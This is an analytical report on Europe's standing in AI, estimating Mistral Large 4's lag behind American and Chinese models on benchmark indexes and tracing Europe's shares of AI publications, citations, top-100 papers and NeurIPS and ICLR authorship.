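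The gap varies widely by subject. Raschka (2026) breaks Large 4's result down into 40.6 for knowledge work, 31.7 for general knowledge, 18.9 for coding and 13.0 for science. Weighted the same way, Claude Opus 5.5 would score about 60 for science and Kimi K3.1 Pro about 38.

*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's claim to lead open-weight models in agentic coding, where a model writes and tests software with little supervision. The coding result is hard to reconcile with that claim. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28% on the larger of the index's two coding benchmarks, which alone gives it 16.8 points in the coding category. It would overtake Large 4 with just over 5% on the other benchmark, and it very probably scored more than that.

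### How far to trust the index

The index consists mainly of English text, as Artificial Analysis acknowledges. Mistral trained Large 4 on more than 160 languages, including every official language of the EU, so the score may understate the model's value to a Greek or Polish user.

AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge the largest knowledge-work benchmark, which makes up 15% of the index. Artificial Analysis uses judges from all three companies to reduce bias towards any one family of models. The judges could still favour American models, but that would hurt Chinese models too, so it would not explain why Large 4 trails them. Knowledge work is also Large 4's best category.

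The choice of benchmarks makes a bigger difference. 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026) reports that the preview of Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index. The leading American models had scored 53 on version 4.3 when Artificial Analysis introduced it a few weeks earlier. Large 4 therefore had about 72% of the leaders' score on the old benchmarks and 45% on the new ones, although the model had hardly changed. The gap between the best open-weight model and the overall leader also grew from three points to 12 when Artificial Analysis changed versions.

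### What people prefer

On Arena, a public website that ranks models, a visitor types a request, receives answers from two unnamed models and votes for the answer they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings, much as chess federations rate players. If one model's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

Stanford HAI found that the best American model's Arena rating was 2.7% higher than the best Chinese model's in March 2026. Top ratings were around 1,500, so the lead was about 40 points, and Arena's rating formula predicts that the American model would win about 56% of the votes between the two. The percentage lead itself means little because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If Arena added 1,000 points to every rating, the same votes would produce a lead of 1.6%.

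By October the gap looked much larger on Artificial Analysis's index, at 58 to 46. That does not show that the United States pulled away after March, because many requests on Arena are easy enough for any good model to answer well, while the new version of the index deliberately uses hard tasks. Developers in both countries have also released newer models since. In late November, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and cybersecurity.

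### The lag in months

A lag in months is easier to interpret than a gap in points, and it can be compared across indexes with different scales. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures how far open-weight models trail closed ones in this way. If a model comes out on date *D*, and a rival first reached at least the same score on date *T*, the lag is *D* − *T*. The same method works for countries.

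The most direct comparison uses an older Mistral model and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from dozens of benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates both the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150.

Mistral Medium 3 came out on 7 May 2025, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 135.3. OpenAI's o1-preview, which scores 135.9, came out on 12 September 2024, so the lag behind the United States was 7.8 months. The lag behind China was 3.5 months, because the first Chinese model in Epoch AI's data to score as high, DeepSeek-R1, came out on 20 January 2025.

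Epoch AI's interval for Medium 3 runs from 132.2 to 139.5. If the true score were at the top of that range, the first American model to match it would be OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, and the lag would shrink to 4.6 months. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so the interval spans about six months of progress.

When Medium 3 came out, it was 11.8 points behind the leading model, OpenAI's o3. At 14 points a year, Mistral would have needed ten months to reach o3's score. This estimate of the lag is longer than 7.8 months because o3 was well ahead of most American models at the time.

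For Large 4, the calculation needs a chain of comparisons, since the older models that it matches took earlier versions of the tests:

1. Large 4 scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of Artificial Analysis's index. DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, a Chinese model from August, had scored 36 on the nearly identical version 4.3.
2. In August, that DeepSeek model had the same score as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on an earlier version, according to Willison (2026).
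3. GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June 2026, 3.7 months before Large 4.
4. On a still earlier version, GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4, as yaroslavvb found. GPT-5.4 came out on 5 March 2026, 7.1 months before Large 4.

The lag estimated from this chain is probably slightly too long, because Large 4 scored two points higher than the DeepSeek model at the first step. A bigger problem is that models with equal scores on one version may score differently on the next.

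Epoch AI's index shows a longer American lead. GLM-5.2 scores 152.7, a level that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed in November 2025. If Large 4 is about as capable as GLM-5.2, it was 10.6 months behind the United States.

| Mistral model | Index | First American match | Lag | First Chinese match | Lag |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medium 3, May 2025 | Epoch AI | o1-preview | 7.8 months | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.5 months |
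| Large 4, October 2026 | Artificial Analysis | GPT-5.4 | 7.1 months | GLM-5.2 | 3.7 months |
| Large 4, October 2026 | Epoch AI, assuming it equals GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | 10.6 months | Qwen3.7-Max | 4.6 months |

The last row is the least certain. Epoch AI's interval for GLM-5.2 runs from 149.0 to 159.7. The low end corresponds to GPT-5, which gives a lag of 14 months, and the high end to GPT-5.5 Pro, which gives a lag of five and a half months.

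Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. China has several developers at that level, compared with one in Europe.

The timing of the comparison also favours Mistral, because a lag is shortest on the day a model comes out and grows until the next one. Before October, Mistral's best model on the current index was Medium 3.5, with a score of 5. The previous model in the Large series, Mistral Large 3, scores 9 in Artificial Analysis' *Análise de inteligência, desempenho e preço do Mistral Large 3*, probably on the same version of the index that gave Large 4's preview 38. Part of that jump came from Large 4's ability to work through a problem step by step before it answers, which Large 3 cannot do. For most of 2026, Europe was much further behind than the table shows.

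### If Google DeepMind counts as European

Counting Google DeepMind as British would improve Europe's position on model quality even more than on the number of models. With Gemini 4 Argon included, Europe's best model would be eight points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's index instead of 32, and ahead of every Chinese model.

Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind as American in the data behind its capability scores, but another of its datasets assigns Gemini 3 Pro to the United Kingdom. The British label makes sense in a discussion of European talent, because some of the researchers who build Gemini are based in London. But an American company owns the model and decides who may use it. Even if Gemini counts as British, the EU27's best model is still Large 4.

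### Small and specialised models

General indexes can miss strengths in narrower fields. For example, Artificial Analysis tests speech and languages other than English separately and doesn't count the results in its Intelligence Index.

Large 4's best independent result is in cybersecurity. It scored 50 on Artificial Analysis's index for that field, level with the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, and 82% on one of the tests. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, cites its security results as evidence that Europe can compete in AI. They show that a European model can match a good Chinese one in a commercially useful field.

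Mistral's small models, which are cheaper to run, look less promising than its reputation for them suggests. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Small 4 (Reasoning)* gives that model 11 points on an earlier version of the index, compared with a median of 8 for open-weight models of similar size. But the best small Chinese models are far better than the median. In August, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B scored one point less than DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which Large 4 later beat by two. So Qwen, with 27 billion parameters, was probably within a few points of Large 4, which has almost 40 times as many. The difference in running costs would be smaller, since Large 4 uses only 49 billion parameters at a time.

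Europe's clearest success with a specialised model is AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence. Google-owned DeepMind built it in London. It far outperformed its rivals in the 2020 blind competition for predicting protein structures, and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the work.

### Open-source projects and users

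Europe does much better in open-source software than in leading models. Stanford HAI counted AI projects with at least ten stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users give stars to projects they like or want to follow. In 2025 the United States had 31.7% of these projects, Europe 24.5% and China 11.0%. China's true share is higher, because many Chinese developers use domestic platforms instead.

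Europe therefore had more than three-quarters as many of these projects as the United States, in a year when it had two notable models and the United States had at least 50. The ten-star minimum removes most abandoned projects and student exercises, but it is still low, and a minor library with a dozen followers counts the same as a popular tool for running other people's models. The figures suggest that Europe has plenty of people who can build AI software, but they are not evidence that those people have the money or computing power to train a leading model.

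Some European companies now build on Chinese models instead of European ones. Ecosia, a Berlin-based search engine, moved its AI services from OpenAI to Mistral in May 2026, then dropped Mistral in October. It now uses the Chinese models Qwen, GLM and Kimi through Melious, a European platform, according to *德国搜索引擎 Ecosia 押注中国开源 AI 模型* (杨, 2026), which relays a Politico interview. Ecosia's founder, Christian Kroll, complained of overloaded servers and said Mistral's quality was disappointing and its model was a full year behind its competitors. He said the switch had halved Ecosia's costs and improved performance.

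A lag of a year is plausible for the models Mistral offered between May and September. It is longer than the lag estimated above for Large 4, but Ecosia almost certainly wasn't describing that model, which had been in public preview for only two days when the interview appeared.

Some of Ecosia's other reasons were unrelated to quality. Kroll objected to France's reliance on nuclear power and argued that Mistral's international investors made it less than fully sovereign. Cadot (2026), in *L'Allemand Ecosia lâche Mistral et ose évoquer l'énergie nucléaire française*, considered the complaint about nuclear power audacious, given how Germany generates its own electricity. One customer's decision is weak evidence about the market, but it fits the test results. Ecosia wanted models it could run through a European provider, and Mistral's main competitors in that category are Chinese.

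## How has Europe's share of AI publications changed since 2000?

The EU27's share of the world's AI papers fell from about 30% in 2000 to about 12% in 2025, while China's rose from 5% to 36%. China has stayed ahead of Europe since about 2018, though the date depends on the database and on which countries count as Europe. European researchers still publish far more AI papers than they did in 2000, but their output may have stopped growing in 2024.

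### The long series

The longest series comes from Hung, who uses fractional counting and lists the EU27 and the United Kingdom separately:

| Year | EU27 | United Kingdom | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2000 | 29.5% | 8.0% | 27.6% | 4.9% |
| 2005 | 22.3% | 5.1% | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| 2010 | 23.0% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 28.7% |
| 2015 | 23.2% | 4.3% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| 2020 | 17.3% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 20.6% |
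| 2025 | 12.4% | 2.7% | 12.0% | 35.9% |

Hung seems to have downloaded the data in September 2025, so the last row probably covers only part of that year.

The United States and the EU27 together published 57% of the world's AI papers in 2000 and 24% in 2025. Their shares fell by almost the same proportion, 58% for the EU27 and 56% for the United States.

The two shares fell at different times, though. The EU27 lost seven percentage points between 2000 and 2005, held steady until 2015, and then lost 47% of its remaining share by 2025. The American share fell fastest before 2010, recovered somewhat by 2020 and then fell again. It was 23% lower in 2025 than in 2015, a smaller decline than Europe's.

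Like China, India increased its share, from 1.1% in 2000 to 9.8% in 2025, while Japan's fell from 8.9% to 3.1%. Europe's decline is therefore partly a result of more countries doing AI research.

The EU27 figures almost certainly exclude the United Kingdom even for the years before Brexit, although Hung's description leaves some doubt. Germany, France and Spain together account for 47% of the EU27 total in both 2015 and 2020, and that share would have jumped if the United Kingdom had dropped out of the total in between.

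### When China overtook Europe

China passed the EU27 twice. Hung writes that China overtook both the EU27 and the United States by the mid-2000s, which is roughly right, but the EU27 was back in front by 2015. Hung also reports how much each share changed from the year before, so it is possible to work out a few of the missing years:

| Year | EU27 | China | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2005 | 22.3% | 18.3% | EU27 |
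| 2009 | 22.6% | 29.4% | China |
| 2010 | 23.0% | 28.7% | China |
| 2014 | 24.6% | 19.1% | EU27 |
| 2015 | 23.2% | 17.0% | EU27 |
| 2019 | 18.6% | 20.3% | China |

China first took the lead between 2005 and 2009, lost it to the EU27 between 2010 and 2014, and regained it between 2015 and 2019. The EU27 returned to first place because China's share had fallen by more than ten points, while the EU27's own share was almost the same as before.

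A similar bulge appears in Scopus, a catalogue of research owned by the publisher Elsevier. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) note a spike and then a drop in Chinese papers around 2008. They suspect that the spike came from a Chinese government science programme that began in 2006 and from other funding and incentives, and that the EU's main research programme of 2007 to 2013 may have caused a small rise in European papers around the same time. Neither explanation accounts for the drop in China's output.

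In Scopus data starting in 1998, however, Europe was consistently the largest publisher of AI papers, according to Shoham and colleagues. In 2017, Europe published 28% of the papers, China 25% and the United States 17%.

That report defines "Europe" as 44 countries, including the United Kingdom, and uses full rather than fractional counting. The broader definition may be enough to explain why China never led in Scopus during those years. In Hung's figures for 2010, the EU27 and the United Kingdom together had 26.9% of the papers, less than two percentage points behind China, and adding Switzerland, Norway and the rest of the continent could have closed the gap.

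A year later, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2019* (2019) put China's share for 2018 at 28% and Europe's at just over 27%. The same passage repeated that Europe had consistently been the largest publisher, which was true of earlier years but no longer true in 2018. Borak, in *Report shows China publishes the most AI research papers*, correctly reported that China had narrowly overtaken Europe.

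Other sources give dates close to that:

- Stanford HAI, now using OpenAlex and the United Nations' list of European countries, places the change in the late 2010s. It finds that Europe's share has been declining since 2016.
- Yicai's *China Dominates Global AI Research in 2024 for Seventh Year Running* (2025) reports on a Chinese white paper that has China in first place every year since 2018. The white paper probably compares individual countries, in which case the country that China passed in 2018 was the United States.
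- Draux, in *Research on artificial intelligence*, uses Digital Science's Dimensions database and finds the EU27 in first place in the early 2010s, with more than 30,000 papers a year. China had about 13,000 in 2012 and nearly 60,000 in 2023, by which time it had passed the EU27.

The latest plausible date for China overtaking Europe is 2021, based on adding the United Kingdom to Hung's EU27 figures. Together, the EU27 and the United Kingdom had 21.4% of AI publications in 2020, slightly more than China's 20.6%. China reached 23.7% in 2021 and almost certainly took the lead that year. For Europe as a whole, 2018 is a good single estimate, but "between 2015 and 2021" is more careful.

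Europe's long lead in AI papers did not extend to deep learning, the branch of AI behind today's leading models. Stanford HAI also counted deep-learning preprints, which researchers post online, often before peer review. In 2018, North America posted the most, Europe came second, and East Asia had caught up with Europe.

### Why the totals differ so much

Daniel Hook counted about 60,000 AI papers for 2024 using Dimensions, and Stanford HAI counted 258,000. The total is 954,500, about 16 times Hook's, in the white paper by Fudan University and the Shanghai Academy of AI for Science that Yicai covers, as reported in China Daily's *China emerges as global powerhouse in AI publications, white paper says* (2025).

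Most of the difference must come from how each team defines an AI paper. Draux counts papers that Dimensions classifies under artificial intelligence or machine learning, plus those in four fields that apply AI methods or border on them: bioinformatics, computational mathematics, theoretical chemistry and computational psychology. On that broad definition, China alone published nearly 60,000 papers in 2023, about as many as Hook found worldwide a year later. Both used Dimensions, so Hook's definition must be much narrower.

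Draux's totals are also inconsistent. The article lists more than 772,000 papers for the United States over about a decade, or more than 60,000 a year, yet ranks it third in yearly output, behind China with 60,000. The direction of the trend is probably more reliable than the numbers.

Counts based on OpenAlex can also differ, depending on how AI papers are identified. Stanford HAI uses its own classifier, whereas the data Hung uses include only papers that OpenAlex has tagged as artificial intelligence or machine learning. Papers on computer vision or speech recognition are left out if they have neither tag.

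Elsevier used keywords to find AI papers in Scopus. As Shoham and colleagues explain, it used software to extract about 20,000 candidate terms from AI textbooks, course outlines, patents and news articles, then cut the list by hand to 797. The keywords still matched some papers outside AI, since terms such as "neural networks" are also used in biology, so Elsevier trained a classifier on 1,500 hand-picked papers to remove the false matches. The resulting totals were about twice those in the previous year's AI Index, which had also used Scopus, and about half those in a Chinese report based on another catalogue, Web of Science.

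The kinds of publication counted also affect the totals. Stanford HAI's total for 2024 includes about 13,000 books and about 62,500 papers from preprint repositories. The repository papers alone exceed Hook's entire count.

The choice of languages included in a publication count affects China's share most. The series that Our World in Data republishes covers Chinese as well as English, which raises China's share and lowers everyone else's compared with an English-only count such as Stanford HAI's. Leaving out French and German probably reduces Europe's share only slightly, because European AI researchers publish mainly in English.

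The choice between full and fractional counting cannot explain the gap between the world totals of 60,000 and 954,500, because both methods normally count each paper once in a world total.

The sources agree much more closely on shares than on totals. China had 29% of the papers in the white paper's very broad count for 2024 and 33% in Hung's narrower one. Ellis reports that China's output that year matched the combined output of the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU27. Stanford HAI's figures show almost the same result, with 17.8% for China and 18.3% for the United States and Europe together, although they use a different database and a definition that includes four times as many papers. Each source gives a different total for Europe's AI papers, but they mostly agree on where Europe ranks.

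### The apparent collapse in 2024

In Stanford HAI's figures, Europe's share of AI publications fell from 15.2% in 2023 to 11.1% in 2024, mostly because of missing author details.

The shares of AI publications from China, Europe, the United States, India and the rest of the world all fell between 2023 and 2024. Stanford HAI's other chart, which divides the world into seven regions from North America to Sub-Saharan Africa, also shows a fall in every region's share. The only category to grow was papers of unknown country, which rose from 20.7% to 39.3%.

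The simplest correction is to exclude the papers whose country is unknown and recalculate each share from the rest. If a country's published share is *s* and the unknown share is *u*, its corrected share is *s*/(1 − *u*). For Europe in 2023, this gives 15.22%/(1 − 0.2065), or 19.2%.

| | Published, 2023 | Published, 2024 | Known countries only, 2023 | Known countries only, 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
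| Europe | 15.2% | 11.1% | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| China | 23.2% | 17.8% | 29.2% | 29.2% |
| United States | 9.2% | 7.3% | 11.6% | 12.0% |
| India | 9.2% | 7.6% | 11.6% | 12.4% |

On this basis, Europe's share fell by one percentage point instead of four, about as fast as in other recent years. China's share stayed level, and the shares of the United States and India rose slightly.

The correction could easily be wrong by a few percentage points if the papers without a country come from a different mix of places than the rest. The causes of missing affiliations, such as an unusual way of writing an institution's name, may be more common in some countries than in others.

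Hung's figures offer a partial check because the national shares add up to 100%, with no share for papers of unknown origin. China's share in 2023 was 29.6%, very close to the corrected 29.2%. Its 2024 share was 33.1%, well above the corrected figure, so China may have continued to gain that year instead of standing still. But Hung's data also come from OpenAlex and omit papers with no country recorded, so they provide little evidence of where those papers came from.

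The figures for the two years also come from different editions of the AI Index. The later edition puts the fall in the American share at three percentage points, although the two published figures differ by only 1.9. Stanford HAI may have revised its 2023 figure upwards without publishing the new one, or it may have compared the United States in 2024 with all of North America in 2023, which had 10.3%. If it did revise the American figure, Europe's 15.2% may also be out of date.

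### Fewer papers, or a smaller share?

A region's share can fall while its output grows if the rest of the world's output grows faster. Hung makes this point about both the EU27 and the United States but gives no paper counts.

The EU27 appears to have published roughly 2.7 times as many AI papers in 2024 as in 2000, even though its share of the world total fell from 29.5% to about 13.2%. Hook's world total grew about sixfold over the same period, from just under 10,000 papers to 60,000. The estimate is approximate because it combines a share from one database with a total from another, but the EU27's output would have fallen only if the world total had grown by a factor of less than 2.2.

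The same test can be applied to 2015–2024, when the EU27's share fell fastest. For the EU27's output to hold steady, the world total had to grow by a factor of about 1.75. The white paper's total tripled. Stanford HAI's series, which starts two years earlier, grew by a factor of 2.5.

Quartz's *Europe publishes more AI papers than the US or China* reports that the number of AI papers in Scopus grew by 8% in Europe in 2017, compared with 13% in the United States and 17% in China, so Europe lost ground to both even though its output rose. Europe published about 18,000 AI papers that year, an estimate based on Shoham and colleagues' finding that universities produced about 16,000, or 88% of the total.

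This may no longer be true. Applying the corrected shares to Stanford HAI's world totals gives Europe about 46,600 papers in 2023 and 46,900 in 2024, an increase of less than 1%. Growth in world output slowed from 19.7% in 2023 to 6.3% in 2024, and a region that is losing share can publish more papers each year only if world output grows fast enough to offset the loss.

Even that small increase depends on the assumption about unknown papers. If European researchers wrote 13% of those papers in 2024 instead of 18%, Europe's output fell by about a tenth. In Hung's provisional figures for 2025, the EU27's share fell by another 6.3%, so the world total would have to grow by more than 6.7% for the EU27's output to rise.

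Research funding may partly explain Europe's slower growth. Draux found that the number of AI research grants in the EU was roughly flat between 2012 and 2020, while China's rose from 4,267 to 7,345 and overtook the EU's. These are counts of grants, not amounts of money, so a few large awards could outweigh many small ones. The explanation also fits the United Kingdom badly, since the number of British grants doubled over those years but the country's share of papers was about the same in 2020 as in 2010.

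### The leading European countries

Germany and the United Kingdom publish the most AI papers in Europe, and they have been almost level since 2015. These are Hung's figures for their shares of the world total, along with those for France and Spain:

| Country | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 6.4% | 4.6% | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| United Kingdom | 8.0% | 3.9% | 4.1% | 2.7% |
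| France | 4.8% | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.7% |
| Spain | 3.1% | 2.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |

Hung lists only these four European countries, so another, such as Italy, may rank above Spain.

The United Kingdom was well ahead in 2000 but fell behind Germany between 2005 and 2010. Germany has kept more of its share than the other three countries, but it still lost more than half. The others each lost about two-thirds.

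The United Kingdom and Germany are also the top two European countries in other databases. *AI articles, by selected country*, a chart by the US government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, uses Scopus data from 2003 to 2022 and includes only these two European countries among its six. Stanford HAI ranked the United Kingdom fourth and Germany fifth for AI journal papers from 2015 to 2018, behind China, the United States and India. Some smaller European countries publish a lot for their size, with Switzerland, the Netherlands and Luxembourg among the countries with the most deep-learning preprints per person.

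No European country is now a large publisher on its own. In Hung's figures for 2025, Germany is slightly behind Japan and South Korea and has less than a third of India's share. The EU27's total is high because many countries contribute to it. The 24 members other than Germany, France and Spain produced 56% of the EU27's papers in 2025, up from 51% in 2000.

France ranks third in Europe for AI papers, well behind Germany and the United Kingdom, but in the first count for 2024 it had all three of Europe's notable AI models.

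## How influential is European AI research?

European AI papers attract about as many citations each as American ones, and clearly more than Chinese ones. But the United States leads in the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024. American institutions contributed to 46 of them, while the United Kingdom had the highest European total, with nine. "Europe" here means the countries the United Nations lists as European, unless the text says EU27.

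### Shares of all citations

Counting how often other papers refer to a region's research gives a rough measure of its influence. On this measure Europe is close behind China, according to Stanford HAI:

| Year | China | Europe | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | 22.6% | 20.9% | 13.0% |
| 2024 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 12.6% |

China published 50% more papers than Europe in 2023, so its lead of less than two points in citations is surprisingly small. China overtook Europe and the United States in citations in the late 2010s, at about the same time it took the lead in papers. The declines in 2024 may only reflect that year's jump in papers with no known country.

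China is much further ahead in Digital Science's data. Ellis reports that it had more than 40% of the world's citation attention in 2024, about twice Stanford HAI's figure. Chinese research may be stronger within Digital Science's narrower definition of AI. The two sources may also calculate shares differently. Stanford HAI's shares add up to 100% even though it credits a paper to every country involved. If Digital Science gives China all the citations of every paper with a Chinese author, and doesn't scale countries' shares to total 100%, that alone would make its figure higher.

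### Citations per paper

A region's relative citation rate is its share of citations divided by its share of papers, where 1 is the world average. Both shares are corrected to exclude items with no known country. In 2023, 7.54% of citations had no known country, so Europe's corrected share of citations was 20.90%/(1 − 0.0754), or 22.6%. Its corrected share of papers was 19.2%, which gives a relative citation rate of 1.18.

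| 2023, known countries only | Share of papers | Share of citations | Relative citation rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11.6% | 14.1% | 1.22 |
| Europe | 19.2% | 22.6% | 1.18 |
| Rest of the world | 28.4% | 32.3% | 1.14 |
| China | 29.2% | 24.4% | 0.84 |
| India | 11.6% | 6.6% | 0.57 |

Europe's rate is only 3% below the American one and only slightly above the rate for the rest of the world, a group that includes Canada, Australia and Singapore. European research therefore does well on average but does not stand out.

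In 2024, Europe's citation rate was 1.02 times the American rate, up from 0.97 in 2023. A change that small could easily come from gaps in the data, so the two are best treated as level. Stanford HAI doesn't give the share of 2024 citations whose region is unknown, but this comparison doesn't need it, because correcting for it would change both rates by the same factor.

The biggest weakness in this calculation is the papers not assigned to a country. They made up a fifth of all papers in 2023 but received less than a tenth of the citations, so the calculation overstates the citation rate of whichever region wrote most of them. If half were European, Europe's rate would drop from 1.18 to 0.97.

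Stanford HAI appears to group citations by the year the cited paper came out, as the calculation requires. If it groups them by the year of the citing paper instead, the totals include citations to older work, from years when Europe had a larger share of the world's papers. That would also raise Europe's rate.

Citation habits also make the rate a less reliable measure of influence. A paper on a popular machine-learning method has many more potential readers than one on formal logic, and the rate isn't adjusted for each region's mix of subjects. Researchers also tend to cite colleagues in their own country, which should help large research communities most. China's rate is below average despite that advantage, but Stanford HAI counts only English-language papers, so it misses citations in Chinese-language journals.

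Collaboration across borders probably raises Europe's citation rate. Papers with authors in several countries usually attract more citations than purely domestic ones, and every country involved gets full credit for them. Such collaboration is easier in Europe because a German researcher, for example, has many foreign colleagues within a few hours' travel.

The European average also hides a difference between the United Kingdom and the EU27. Times Higher Education's *Collaborate globally to retain strength in AI research, UK urged* (2026) reports an analysis by the publisher Elsevier, in which 26.7% of British AI papers were among the world's most-cited 10%. The figure for AI papers worldwide was 18.2%, which is above 10% presumably because AI papers attract more citations than research in general. Daniel Hook of Digital Science likewise found that British papers get a lot of attention relative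 to their number, but warned that the EU27 risks falling behind in visibility. The EU27's rate is therefore probably somewhat below the European average of 1.18.

A country with a low citation average can also produce a great deal of influential work. Poleg's *U.S. vs. China in Highly Cited AI Research* counts papers in the most-cited tenth for their field and year, and finds that China has overtaken the United States. China publishes so much that it can lead in highly cited papers even though its typical paper is cited less.

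### The 100 most-cited papers

The American lead is shrinking at the very top as well. Each year Stanford HAI lists the 100 AI papers with the most citations and counts how many involve each country:

| Year of publication | United States | China | Germany | United Kingdom | Switzerland |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 64 | 33 | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 58 | 34 | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 50 | 34 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
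| 2024 | 46 | 41 | 8 | 9 | 7 |

The Swiss figure for 2023 is deduced from two editions of Stanford HAI's chart, which together allow only one value. For 2021 and 2022, the chart does not clearly show which bar belongs to which European country.

Britain, Germany and Switzerland together contributed to between nine and 24 of the papers for 2024. The range is wide because full counting credits a joint paper to each country involved. Their figures add up to 24, which is the number of papers if no two of them worked together, but the number falls to nine if every German and Swiss paper also had a British author. Such overlap is common, as the ten places in the chart have 155 credits for only 100 papers. France, the Netherlands and other European countries may add a few more papers.

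*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the Japanese bank MUFG, credits China, including Hong Kong, with 56 of the top papers. That is the sum of Stanford HAI's 41 for China and 15 for Hong Kong. Universities in mainland China and Hong Kong often work together, so the sum probably counts some papers twice and the true number is probably lower.

Even with the maximum of 24 papers for Europe, the top 100 contrasts sharply with the average citation rate. Europe published about 50% more papers than the United States in 2024, but the United States had nearly twice as many in the top 100, so an American paper was almost three times as likely to make the list. If other European countries contributed six more papers, an American paper would still be 2.3 times as likely to make it.

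The list may understate European work. For the top 100 in its 2025 edition, Stanford HAI assigned each organisation to the country of its headquarters, so papers from Google's European laboratories may count as American.

The list is also very short, so a few papers can change a country's total greatly. Australia went from two papers in 2023 to 14 in 2024, but its research is unlikely to have improved sevenfold in a year. The European rise from 14 credits to 24 deserves the same caution. Recent lists can also change as citations accumulate.

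The American decline is easier to trust because it has lasted for three years and fits a wider trend. NBER's *China's Rise in Global Research* describes a study of 44 million papers across all the sciences, which found that the American share of publications in top journals fell from 60% in 1980 to about 24% in 2022, while China's rose from almost nothing to 32%.

None of the 15 organisations that Stanford HAI shows for the top 100 AI papers is European. Google and Stanford University lead for 2024 with seven papers each, followed by Microsoft and the Chinese Academy of Sciences with five each. Europe's contributions are presumably spread more thinly across institutions.

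### The leading conferences

AI researchers publish much of their best work at peer-reviewed conferences. Two of the most prestigious are the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) and the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). Each accepts about a quarter of submissions.

The Economist recorded where the lead author of each NeurIPS 2025 paper worked. Because every paper has only one lead author in this count, it is safe to add the countries together:

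| Place of work | Lead authors | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 2,152 | 37.3% |
| United States | 1,810 | 31.4% |
| Europe | 921 | 16.0% |
| – EU27 | 550 | 9.5% |
| – United Kingdom | 230 | 4.0% |
| – Switzerland | 129 | 2.2% |
| South Korea | 244 | 4.2% |

The United Kingdom and Switzerland supplied 39% of Europe's lead authors, so leaving them out greatly changes the result. Switzerland, with about nine million people, had more lead authors than France (103). Germany led the EU27 with 210.

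In 2016 the United Kingdom ranked second and France third, both ahead of China, according to the version of these rankings in MUFG's newsletter. By 2025 they had fallen to fourth and ninth, respectively. *The New Map of Frontier AI Research at NeurIPS 2025* (Praas, Balland and colleagues, 2025) found that China had become the largest contributor and was growing faster than any other region.

Counting every author gives a similar order. The *NeurIPS 2025 Venue Overview* from Paper Copilot, a website that tracks conference papers, lists 12,046 authors in China, 9,058 in the United States, 1,120 in South Korea, 1,044 in the United Kingdom and 924 in Germany.

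Estimates for ICLR depend much more on the method. In an analysis of the 2026 conference, the computer scientist Dmytro Lopushanskyy attributed about 44% of papers to mainland China, 32% to the United States and less than 10% to Europe, according to the South China Morning Post's *‘Basically a Chinese racket’* (2026). Those shares cover only the 50 institutions with the most papers, which lowers Europe's share if its research is spread across many mid-sized universities. When Lopushanskyy divided the credit for each paper among all its institutions, China had 28.1% and the United States 28.3%.

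Even the fractional figures may be too low, because some authors give an affiliation such as "Department of Computer Science" without naming a university. Sallan (2026) points out in *Countries Contributing to ICLR 2025* that Lopushanskyy's data often label these as "Other". Sallan instead used 504 papers from the previous year's conference that were in Scopus, where addresses usually include a country. The United States came first and China second, followed by the United Kingdom and Canada. Germany and France were the most active EU countries.

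A figure of less than 10% for Europe is very likely too low. ELLIS's *ICLR 2026* (2026) reports that 11.1% of the accepted papers had at least one author from ELLIS, a network of European machine-learning researchers. That count leaves out European researchers outside the network.

The EU27 looks weaker compared with small Asian countries. AI World's *Most ICLR papers written in China* (2026) looked at the 100 leading institutions outside the United States and China, and found that South Korea and Singapore were competitive with the whole EU27. Those two countries together have about an eighth of the EU27's population, but they had 401 lead authors at NeurIPS, compared with the EU27's 550.

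### Is Europe thin at the top?

If European research were good on average but thin at the top, Europe's share should shrink as the selection gets stricter. It shrinks only a little. What stands out is how much the American share grows:

| Measure | Europe | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All AI papers, 2024, known countries only | 18.2% | 12.0% | 29.2% |
| Lead authors at NeurIPS 2025 | 16.0% | 31.4% | 37.3% |
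| Credits for oral papers at ICLR 2026 | 15% | 40% | 29% |
| Papers in the top 100, 2024 | 9–24, from three countries | 46 | 41 |

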